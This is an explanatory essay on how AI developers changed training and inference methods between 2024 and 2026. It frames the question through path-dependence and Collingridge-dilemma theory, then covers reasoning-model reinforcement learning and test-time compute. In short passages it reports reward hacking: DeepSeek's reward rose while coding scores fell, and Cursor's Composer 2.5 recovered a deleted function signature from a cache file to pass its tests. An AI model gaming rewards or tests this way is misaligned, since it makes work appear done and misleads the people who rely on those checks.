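# How flexible is frontier AI? What the changes of method from 2024 to 2026 show

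## What would it mean for frontier AI to be flexible?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. At the end of 2026 these systems are large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text and then produce text piece by piece, whether the task is a conversation, a computer program or a mathematical proof. A few companies build the leading ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the West and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China.

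Between late 2024 and the end of 2026 these companies changed their methods several times. They began to train models on the models' own attempts at problems with checkable answers, and the models learned to write out long reasoning before replying. They also began to spend much more computation on hard questions. Many split their networks into parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text, and redesigned the components that process long documents. Yet every leading model is still a neural network that learns by gradients (small corrections computed from its errors) on chips made for multiplying large tables of numbers. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, a survey of published designs last updated in April 2026, Raschka begins by noting how surprisingly similar in structure GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is to DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, and asks whether the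 changes between them were fundamental or only refinements.

Both descriptions of the period can be right if they concern different parts of the technology. Flexibility here means how quickly, cheaply and reversibly people can change one of those parts. Economists and technology policy researchers studied this question long before language models existed, mostly through cases where change had become difficult.

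### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path-dependent when early events, including accidents, keep shaping its outcome long after they are over. Such a process can end in lock-in, where an earlier choice persists because leaving it has become too costly, whether or not it is the best choice. Economists took their standard example, the typewriter keyboard, from the economic historian Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

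Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter around 1870 to keep its metal typebars from clashing. For years the layout was not firmly established. David estimates that the United States had not much more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and during that decade competitors introduced typewriters without typebars, which didn't need the arrangement. Some had a more sensible keyboard with the home row DHIATENSOR, whose letters can spell over 70 percent of English words. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and from the start typists learned it on Remington's QWERTY machines. Between 1895 and 1905, the main makers of the rival machines began offering QWERTY as an option.

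David finds three conditions behind this outcome. A typewriter was worth little without typists who knew its keys, so the parts of the system depended on one another (technical interrelatedness). Running an office on QWERTY became cheaper as more typists learned it (economies of scale). And retraining a typist on another layout was expensive (quasi-irreversibility of investment). *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article, describes the same conditions in railways. A new line has nearly always taken the gauge of the lines it joins, even where its engineers favoured a different one, and an existing line is slow to convert unless its neighbours convert too.

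The mathematics comes largely from the economist W. Brian Arthur, who studied increasing returns, where each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive. Arthur traced these returns to four sources: large fixed costs spread over more users, improvement through experience, expectations that a popular technology will last, and the direct benefit of using what others use. David explains the dynamics with an urn that starts with one red ball and one blue. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. The chance of drawing red always equals red's share of the urn, so it begins at 1/2 and reaches 4/5 after three reds in a row. In this simple version, the share drifts towards a value that nobody could have predicted. Arthur and two mathematicians proved that in a generalised urn with unbounded increasing returns, a single colour's share goes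 to 1 with probability one. Which colour wins depends mostly on the first few draws.

Once a technology has won, users leave it only if leaving pays. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, a set of online notes, gives the condition as a comparison between the discounted value of the gain and the cost of switching. If g₁, g₂ and so on are the gains in each future year, r is the discount rate and C is the switching cost, a user moves when

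g₁/(1 + r) + g₂/(1 + r)² + … > C.

When the gains from switching methods depend on what others use, users can be stuck with their current method even though they would all be better off switching together, because no one gains by switching alone.

The same inequality shows why persistence is poor evidence of a bad outcome. If C is larger than everything on the left, for society as well as for each user, then staying put is the right decision. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis made this objection from 1990 onwards. In 1995 they distinguished three kinds of case. In the first, history matters but nobody loses by it. In the second, people regret a choice that was sensible given what they knew. In the third, people knew of a better option within reach and still didn't take it. Only the third is a failure that someone could have put right, and they doubted that the keyboard was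 an example of it. David had relied on US Navy experiments of the 1940s, in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. Klein (2007), in *Paul David on Path Dependence*, notes that critics have seriously contested the facts about the keyboard and about David's other favourite cases, such as alternating against direct current and VHS against Beta. David (1997), in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics*, rejected the classification as of limited use to historians and misleading about policy. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, he maintained that the policy implications are subtler than the critics presume.

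We don't need to settle that dispute to answer a question about AI. Whatever the truth about typewriters, Liebowitz and Margolis are right that a method's long survival does not by itself show that a better one lost out. David's history also shows how the flexible part of a system can end up serving a part that is locked in. In the 1890s, the cost of converting machines was falling while the cost of converting typists was rising. Manufacturers could easily change the keyboard, so they adapted it to the typists, who could not change.

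### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who wrote on technology policy in Britain, argued that avoiding a technology's harms requires both knowing that they exist or are coming and being able to change the technology, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), Collingridge claimed that these two conditions seldom occur together. Evgeny Morozov chose a short statement of this claim for Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is apparent, change has become slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use would have been simple to change, but nobody could have predicted its effects on the air or the layout of social life. By the time everyone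 could see these effects, other things depended on the car.

Collingridge called that dependence entrenchment, and Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, relate it to Arthur's lock-in. The obstacle is partly technical, since changing one developed technology means changing others that have grown up around it. It is also political, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points to the constituencies that form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing.

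In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt (2010) find that the dilemma rests on three assumptions, about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. They also note that Collingridge is not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". This makes the dilemma hard to apply to AI, because the technology's parts differ in age. A particular model may be only a few months old when its successor replaces it, while the standard procedure for computing gradients came into use in the 1980s. Anyone asking whether it is still early for AI therefore has to say which part they mean.

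Collingridge also tried to describe what makes some technologies harder to correct than others. Genus and Stirling trace this work through the 1980 book and *The Management of Scale* (1992), and list four marks of an inflexible technology: large units, long lead times, high capital cost and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Collingridge applied them to nuclear power, system-built high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. Such projects may be economical once they run, but a mistaken decision to build one takes years to discover and is expensive to correct. Collingridge and Margetts (1994) examined the computerisation of the British social security system in *Can Government Information-Systems Be Inflexible Technology*, and argued that large government computing projects can also meet the criteria.

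Some parts of frontier AI would be much more flexible than others. A data centre full of specialised chips is large and expensive, and it needs a large power supply. A new rule for scoring a model's practice answers is a few lines of code that a developer can delete the next day, although the training run that used it may have cost a lot.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. Croy makes two good objections. The first is that ease of correction itself costs money, and nobody can estimate how much of it is worth paying for early on, when Collingridge most wants it. The second is that counting options is meaningless because every decision closes some and opens others, so we need to know whether the remaining options include desirable ones. This second objection applies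 directly to the AI developers. Their many changes over two years are weak evidence of flexibility unless we know what those changes cost and what else was possible. Genus and Stirling add Collingridge's distinction between correcting errors and controlling a technology's direction, where control means that society at large can redirect it at reasonable cost. A company that can easily replace its own methods can correct its errors, but this may not give anyone else control over the technology's direction.

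### Five levels of a language model

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion weights and, Raschka reports, uses 37 billion of them for any one token. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single addition or multiplication. Each weight in use takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model that uses N weights needs about 2N FLOPs for each token it writes. For DeepSeek V3, that is about 74 billion FLOPs.

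This technology has five parts, or "levels", that could in principle be replaced, each with its own expense and difficulty. The lowest level is the chips. Nearly all of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, which developers run on accelerators, chips built for that purpose, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

Above them is the learning rule. During training a loss function L measures how wrong the network's output was; for next-token prediction it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. An algorithm called backpropagation works backwards through the network and finds how L would respond to a small change in each weight w. Training then moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

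w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. This is gradient training. The backward pass takes about twice the computation of the forward one, so learning from a token costs around 6N FLOPs.

Architecture is the arrangement of the weights. The dominant architecture is the transformer, a stack of similar blocks. In each block, a step called attention lets every token draw information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. DeepSeek V3 has 61 blocks. Most of the design changes Raschka catalogues are inside the block, for example in how attention stores information from earlier tokens.

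The fourth level is the training method, meaning what the model learns from and in what order. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text. Post-training covers everything done to the weights afterwards, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, shows that the training method can change while the architecture, the level below, stays the same. DeepSeek built R1 on the V3 architecture it had published a month earlier, so the change that drew so much attention was in the training.

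Finally, a developer can use more computation at answer time, by letting a finished model write more tokens before it answers, or by making several attempts and choosing among them. At about 2N FLOPs per token, an answer that takes 20,000 tokens of working uses at least a hundred times as much computation as one that takes 200, with the same weights on the same chips.

The levels depend on one another. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) describes modern deep-learning software as essentially a set of engines for automatic differentiation, written to make backpropagation easy. Anyone trying a different learning rule would therefore lack most of the tools. The paper also gives the example of spiking networks, whose artificial neurons, like biological ones, respond only when their inputs change. Researchers have proposed these networks since the 1990s, and they use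 less energy, but they never caught on, largely because they run badly on standard hardware. The computer scientist Sara Hooker has called this kind of selection by available chips the "hardware lottery". This dependence on existing software and hardware looks like David's technical interrelatedness.

Fishman and Hancox-Li's second example, however, is hard to explain by lock-in. A standard artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a nonlinear function f, giving f(Σ wᵢxᵢ). In a biological neuron, the branches that receive the signals transform each input before the sum, which is closer to f(Σ wᵢgᵢ(xᵢ)). Researchers have mostly kept the older formula because they adopt what improves results and are not trying to resemble the brain. Switching would take very little effort, often just editing one line of code. The two examples illustrate Liebowitz and Margolis's argument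 well, because both features of neural networks have persisted for decades but lock-in is a plausible explanation for only one of them.

### Five tests for a change of method

These arguments suggest what to ask of any particular change, if the aim is to learn how flexible a level is.

1. How long did it take? The useful interval runs from the first public demonstration of a method to its use in most leading models. Release dates are an imperfect clock, since R1 followed V3 by about a month and the work behind it surely took longer.
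2. How many developers adopted it? Wide adoption shows that a change was feasible for companies with different staff, money and chips. It can also be a warning. Collingridge thought that competition may narrow the choice of technologies when, as Genus and Stirling explain, rivals all race to optimise one trajectory and stop exploring others.
3. What did it cost, counting computation, engineers' time and any equipment or software that became useless?
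4. Has anyone reversed it? Early models from the French company Mistral used sliding-window attention, which lets a token look back only over nearby text. Mistral Small 3.1, of March 2025, appears to have abandoned it. Google had just gone further in the opposite direction with Gemma 3, where five blocks in every six use such a window, against one in two in Gemma 2. When two companies can move in opposite directions within weeks, neither choice can be very firmly locked in.
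5. What did the developer keep? R1 was new in its training and inherited its architecture. A change that leaves four levels alone is evidence about the fifth, and says little about whether the other four could move.

The evidence on these questions is uneven. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose little about the design of their main models, so most of what outsiders know about architecture comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and inspect. Raschka, for example, inferred the Mistral reversal from a configuration file with an empty window setting and a model card that no longer mentioned the feature. Closed models have no such public file. Even for open-weight models, a download reveals little about training. Raschka warns that developers often document their data and training techniques poorly, with exceptions such as OLMo, a series from the non-profit Allen Institute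 for AI that comes with its data and code.

Even full disclosure can leave it unclear why a design works. OLMo 2 moved its normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside a network within a workable range, and added another inside attention. Training became more stable, but the published comparison tests both changes together, so Raschka could not tell how much moving the steps contributed alone.

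## How did reinforcement learning for reasoning spread so fast?

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes a long chain of thought, or intermediate working, before it answers. By the end of February 2025, Google, DeepSeek, xAI and Anthropic all had models of the same kind. The change was mainly in the training method, and developers could make it quickly because it modified a stage they already ran.

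### Post-training before o1

Before o1, developers usually refined a pre-trained model in two steps, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning models, describes as the conventional approach. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to predict good example answers token by token, much as it had learned to predict web pages. The second was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People said which of several answers they preferred, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict these preferences as a score. Developers then trained the language model to produce answers that scored well.

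Both steps have a weakness when the goal is reasoning. Written solutions often leave out the checking and backtracking that produced them, so a model that imitates them has little chance to learn either. A reward model only approximates what people want, and if training continues for long, the language model tends to find answers that exploit the approximation. Researchers call this reward hacking. When DeepSeek trained with a reward model for helpfulness, for example, the reward kept rising while the language model's results on programming problems got worse.

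Post-training also used relatively little computation. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that until about September 2024, most language models used 100 times as much computation in pre-training as in post-training.

### Replacing the judge with a checker

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) drops the reward model wherever a simple program can do its job. One round of training goes like this:

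1. The model writes several complete attempts at the same problem. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program checks each attempt, for example by comparing the final number with the known answer or by running the code against tests. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0.
3. The training software compares each reward with the average for that problem.
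4. It adjusts the weights so that the better attempts become more probable and the worse ones less so, and moves on to new problems.

The best-known formula for the third step comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper that DeepSeek published in February 2024, seven months before o1. Its algorithm is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). If the G attempts at a problem earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

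Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong answer has one of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one attempt were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem provides no training signal. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model solves some of the time.

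In its simplest form, the update for one attempt is

w ← w + η · Aᵢ · ∂ log π(attempt)/∂w,

where π(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to the text it wrote. With an advantage of +1, this is exactly the update that pre-training would make if the attempt were a page of training text. A negative advantage reverses it. GRPO adds two brakes: it limits how much an attempt can gain from a single update, and it penalises the model for drifting too far from a reference copy of itself.

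Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even the tokens of a mistake halfway through a solution that ends up correct. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), is meant to assign credit more precisely by using a value model, another network that predicts the eventual reward from each point in the text. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, and the eventual reward is very hard to predict when the language model may later retract what it wrote. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dropping the value model reduces the number of model copies held in memory from three to two.

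The saving matters, but GRPO was probably not essential. When DeepSeek compared it with PPO on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as well once the researchers tuned one parameter.

### DeepSeek-R1 and what it cost

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reports that large-scale reinforcement learning improved the model's chain of thought. Results kept rising as OpenAI used more computation for that training or let the model think for longer. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on average and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. Gains were smaller where answers are hard to check. People who compared anonymous responses preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a wide margin for mathematics and programming, but not for some ordinary writing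 tasks. OpenAI did not name the algorithm, describe the training problems or say how much computation it used.

DeepSeek gave all three in its account of two models. The first, R1-Zero, tested how far the method could go alone. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, the pre-trained network behind DeepSeek V3, and skipped supervised fine-tuning. It used a short template to instruct the model to put its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it only for a correct result and for following that format. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. A majority vote among several attempts raised it to 86.7 percent.

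The answers also grew longer, although the reward did not depend on length. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start, and "wait" hardly appeared until well into the run. But R1-Zero was unpleasant to use because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

R1, the model meant for users, needed a longer recipe:

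1. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, which people and models had prepared from R1-Zero's output.
2. It ran RLVR again, with an additional reward for staying in one language.
3. It sampled many answers from the result, kept about 600,000 good ones, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
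4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that mixed checkable problems with reward models for helpfulness and safety. To limit reward hacking, it used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps.

The readable examples lowered accuracy at first. After the first stage, AIME accuracy was 59.0 percent, well below R1-Zero's, and the second stage brought it back up to 74.0 percent. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since extended to cover R1, argues that the stages come in this order because new reasoning skills are fragile, and a reward model becomes safe to use only after checkable rewards have made those skills robust.

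| Test | DeepSeek V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics (%) | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Codeforces, competitive programming (rating) | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 | 2061 |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science (%) | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair (%) | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| SimpleQA, factual recall (%) | 24.9 | 30.3 | 30.1 | 47.0 |
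| AlpacaEval 2.0, general instructions (%) | 70.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | – |

R1 doubled V3's score in competition mathematics but gained only about seven points in software repair. DeepSeek attributes the smaller gain to the time it takes to test a repair, which had kept it from running much reinforcement learning on such tasks. The method had gone furthest where answers could be checked quickly and reliably. DeepSeek also left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because it could not easily determine whether a proof was correct.

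Training R1-Zero took 512 Nvidia H800 chips about 198 hours. Training both R1-Zero and R1, and preparing R1's data, took 147,000 chip-hours in total, or $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per hour. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the reinforcement learning cost around $1 million, a figure it repeats in *How far can reasoning models scale*. The disclosed $294,000 excludes the experiments on smaller models and the pre-training of V3, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $6 million. A company without a base model as good as V3 would therefore have had to spend more than $294,000 to match R1's results.

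### Who followed, and how quickly

The table gives the first reasoning model that each developer opened to the public, including previews, and the approximate gap after o1-preview.

| Developer | Model | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | o1-preview | September 2024 | – |
| DeepSeek | R1-Lite-Preview | November 2024 | 2 months |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | November 2024 | 2½ months |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | December 2024 | 3 months |
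| Moonshot AI | Kimi k1 | December 2024 | 3 months |
| xAI | Grok 3 Reasoning | February 2025 | 5 months |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 5 months |
| Mistral | Magistral | June 2025 | 9 months |

Six developers followed within half a year. Four of them, including DeepSeek, did so before DeepSeek released the full R1 and its paper in January 2025, so the spread cannot be due to that paper alone. Meta was slower, and launched its Llama 4 models in April 2025 without a reasoning version.

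The gaps make the change look somewhat faster than it was. OpenAI had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023, and DeepSeek was already training on mathematics with GRPO in early 2024. The method reached most of the leading developers about a year after the *DeepSeekMath* paper. That is still very quick for a change that had such a large effect on what the models could do. Developers didn't have to redesign a network or buy a new kind of chip, and they could try the method on a small model first, as DeepSeek did with one of 30 billion parameters.

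### From a small addition to a large share of training

The first reasoning models used little computing power for reinforcement learning compared with pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75 percent of the chip-hours spent on pre-training. For two models from early 2025, Epoch AI puts the share at less than 1 percent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and less than 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both were first trained on reasoning written by other models, so they needed less reinforcement learning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on this stage, and that raising spending from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains.

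Such a small share could grow quickly. OpenAI showed a graph on which o3 had ten times as much training computation as o1, which came out about four months earlier. Epoch AI infers that the graph counts only reasoning training, because the earliest version of o1 on it scored about 25 percent on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's computation. No model could score that high with so little training in total. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pre-training's computation and grows tenfold every four months, it catches up in eight months. After that it can grow only as fast as the developer's total computing budget, which Epoch AI estimated was growing about fourfold a year.

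In July 2025, ten months after o1-preview, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reported running reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" on the company's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the computation of any earlier run. Jimmy Ba, one of xAI's founders, said at the launch that the cluster had allowed ten times more computation for reinforcement learning than any rival model had used, according to R&D World. xAI published no figures to support either claim, and "at pretraining scale" need not mean that reinforcement learning used as much computation as pretraining. OpenAI seems to have moved in the same direction. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released in August 2025, used less training computation overall than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. It roughly estimates that the new post-training techniques let a developer reach the same performance with a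 tenth of the pretraining computation.

More computation does not help indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues, several of whom worked at Meta, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to run this training. They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve in the computation C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B equal to 1, a run needs nine times C_mid to reach 90 percent of the gain and 99 times C_mid to reach 99 percent. The researchers fitted this curve to the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run, and it closely predicted the second half.

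The ceiling depends on how a developer runs the training. Many popular refinements to the algorithm changed only how fast the score approached its ceiling, but others changed the ceiling itself. One almost trivial change was to compute the model's final layer at higher precision in both the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the weights, which round numbers slightly differently. This raised A from 0.52 to 0.61. The recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend uses only existing components, taken from papers by several companies, which shows how freely developers could still exchange pieces of the method a year after o1.

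The clearest figures for 2026 come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool and builds its models on other developers' open weights. Cursor said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model took more computation than pre-training the base model had, according to Digital Applied, a marketing agency. Creeta reports in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* that Cursor's launch graphic for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, attributes about 85 percent of the model's total computation to Cursor's own further training and reinforcement learning. That would be nearly six times as much as went into the base. But the 85 percent includes some continued pre-training on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone must be lower.

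Cursor is an unusual case, because it specialises in a field with good automatic checks and somebody else paid for its base model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published no comparable split, so the evidence about them is indirect. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the leading laboratories as focused above all on scaling this stage. Scale AI, which supplies training data, told Kantrowitz that most of its work was now for reinforcement learning (*Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, 2026), though it has an obvious interest in the trend. It's reasonable to conclude that the stage has become a major expense at the frontier, but not that it costs more than pre-training there.

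As this training grew, its automatic checks also became harder to trust. Once Composer could solve most of its training problems, Cursor had to create harder ones, and it trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. For some of these, Cursor removed a feature from a working program and asked the model to rebuild it, using the program's own tests as the reward. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the model found workarounds, in one case recovering a deleted function signature from a leftover cache file. A verifiable reward avoids a reward model's errors, but it still measures only what the test checks.

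### Does the training add ability?

R1-Zero's jump from 15.6 to 77.9 percent looks like a new skill, but it may be more reliable use of an existing one. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities that a model gained in pre-training, it will still depend on pre-training however much money developers spend on it.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. It compared base models from the Qwen and Llama families, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions trained with RLVR. The trained versions did much better with one attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems,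 a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percent more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

A made-up example shows how both results can hold at once. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, X and Y, on 2 percent of attempts. Its pass@1 is 2 percent, but its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts, is over 99 percent (1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.994). If training raises its success rate on X to 90 percent and lowers its success rate on Y to zero, then averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 percent while pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 percent.

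Yue and colleagues checked whether the base models were simply guessing by reading the working behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set. The base model had at least one sound derivation for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also found that the base model already gave reasonable probability to the reasoning that its trained version wrote. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave much the same result. Distillation, which trains a student model on a stronger model's written reasoning, did enlarge the set of problems the student could solve.

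DeepSeek's explanation of R1 is surprisingly close to this view. DeepSeek notes in its paper that V3-Base was trained on a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers that OpenAI's models had written. The base model could therefore produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

There are good replies, though. Nvidia researchers working on a project called ProRL reported in 2025 that much longer training on a wider range of tasks let a small model solve some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts. If so, Yue and colleagues may have measured the effect of short training on familiar mathematics. Epoch AI argues that scaling reinforcement learning makes possible tasks that no amount of answer-time computation would. It makes this argument in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a response to the philosopher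 Toby Ord's comparison of the two.

The latest contribution, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), uses repeated sampling to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher on those problems, and then runs reinforcement learning to consolidate the result. Pass@1 and pass@256 rose for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. This shows that a training pipeline containing reinforcement learning can get past the base model's limit. But the new reasoning patterns come from the teacher, as we would expect from Yue and colleagues' finding about distillation, so the result is weaker evidence that a model can pass that limit through reinforcement learning alone.

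The distinction also becomes less sharp as tasks grow longer. If a task has 100 independent steps and each has to go right, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time completes the task about twice in ten billion attempts. At 99 percent per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. Training that produced this improvement would make a practically impossible task feasible, even if it taught the model nothing new about any single step. "Drawing out" seems the better description of what ordinary RLVR did on the short problems in Yue and colleagues' tests, but on the long programming tasks that developers now use for training, the same process can produce abilities that the base model did not have in any practical sense.

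### What the developers kept

On either view, the base model still matters. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush reports that the better Cursor's model predicted text before reinforcement learning, the better it performed afterwards. Khatri and colleagues likewise found that a larger model reached a higher ceiling. R1 started from V3's pre-trained weights, and Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from the downloaded weights of Kimi K2.5.

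The change is also easy to reverse, because a developer whose reinforcement learning goes wrong can start again from the saved base.

The learning rule is the same too. Gradients still update the weights, though they now come from a program's score of the model's own text instead of the correct next token on a web page. The chips did not change either. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, xAI pre-trained Grok 3 on its 200,000-GPU cluster. It later ran Grok 4's reinforcement learning on the same cluster.

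Developers do use the chips differently for reinforcement learning. Much of the chips' time now goes into generating attempts one token at a time, which leaves more of each chip idle. In *R&D vs training compute*, Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, against 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. Developers have adapted with software, for example by having some GPUs generate attempts continuously while others update the weights.

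Demand for bigger base models has continued alongside the new stage. When Cursor launched Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger successor from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computation.

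## What changed when models began to compute more for each answer?

Reinforcement learning taught models to write out long reasoning before they answer. That made it worthwhile to change another level of the technology, inference-time compute, which is the computation a finished model uses on each question. A developer pays for training once, but someone must pay for this extra computation every time the model is used.

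### Ways to spend the computation

The simplest way for a model to compute more for each answer is to write a longer chain of thought, where it can store intermediate results and correct mistakes. This work is serial because each token depends on the ones before it.

The software can also run the model many times on the same question and choose among the results. In majority voting, it returns the most common final answer. In best-of-N, a checker, such as a set of program tests or another model, scores N attempts and the software returns the best. The attempts can run side by side, which saves time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared parallel voting with a longer chain of reasoning on competition mathematics, using a 32-billion-parameter model. The longer chain needed fewer tokens to reach a given accuracy, but parallel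 voting could get there 1.6 times as fast.

Search applies the checker earlier. A scoring model judges partial solutions, and the software extends the promising ones and abandons the rest.

A long agent run uses the most compute. The model works with tools, running a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, sometimes for hours. When the record of the run grows too long for the model to read at once, the model summarizes it and continues from the summary, which is called compaction. Several agents can also divide a task and send each other summaries.

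### What sixteen attempts are worth

If a model solves a task on 20 percent of its attempts, 16 independent attempts will all fail with probability 0.8¹⁶, or about 0.028, so at least one will succeed about 97 percent of the time. A perfect checker could pick out a successful attempt, making an unreliable model reliable with 16 times as much computation.

Formal mathematics has such checkers, since a proof checker does not accept a false proof. Most other checkers make mistakes, and Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives what these cost. Let p be the chance that an attempt is right, τ the share of right attempts that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. If the software returns one of the accepted attempts at random, the chance of a right answer after N attempts is

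S = (a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where a = τp and s = τp + f(1 − p).

The factor in brackets is the chance that the checker accepts at least one attempt, and it approaches 1 as N grows. The factor a/s is the share of accepted attempts that are right, and it does not depend on N. Suppose the same model, which is right on 20 percent of attempts, is used with a checker that passes every right attempt and one in ten wrong ones. Then a is 0.2, s is 0.28, and the final answer is right only 71 percent of the time, whether the model makes 16 attempts or a million.

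*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that programs written by weaker models were more likely to pass a limited set of tests despite being wrong. On short programming tasks, some of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made. Where a wrong program does damage, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if computation was free.

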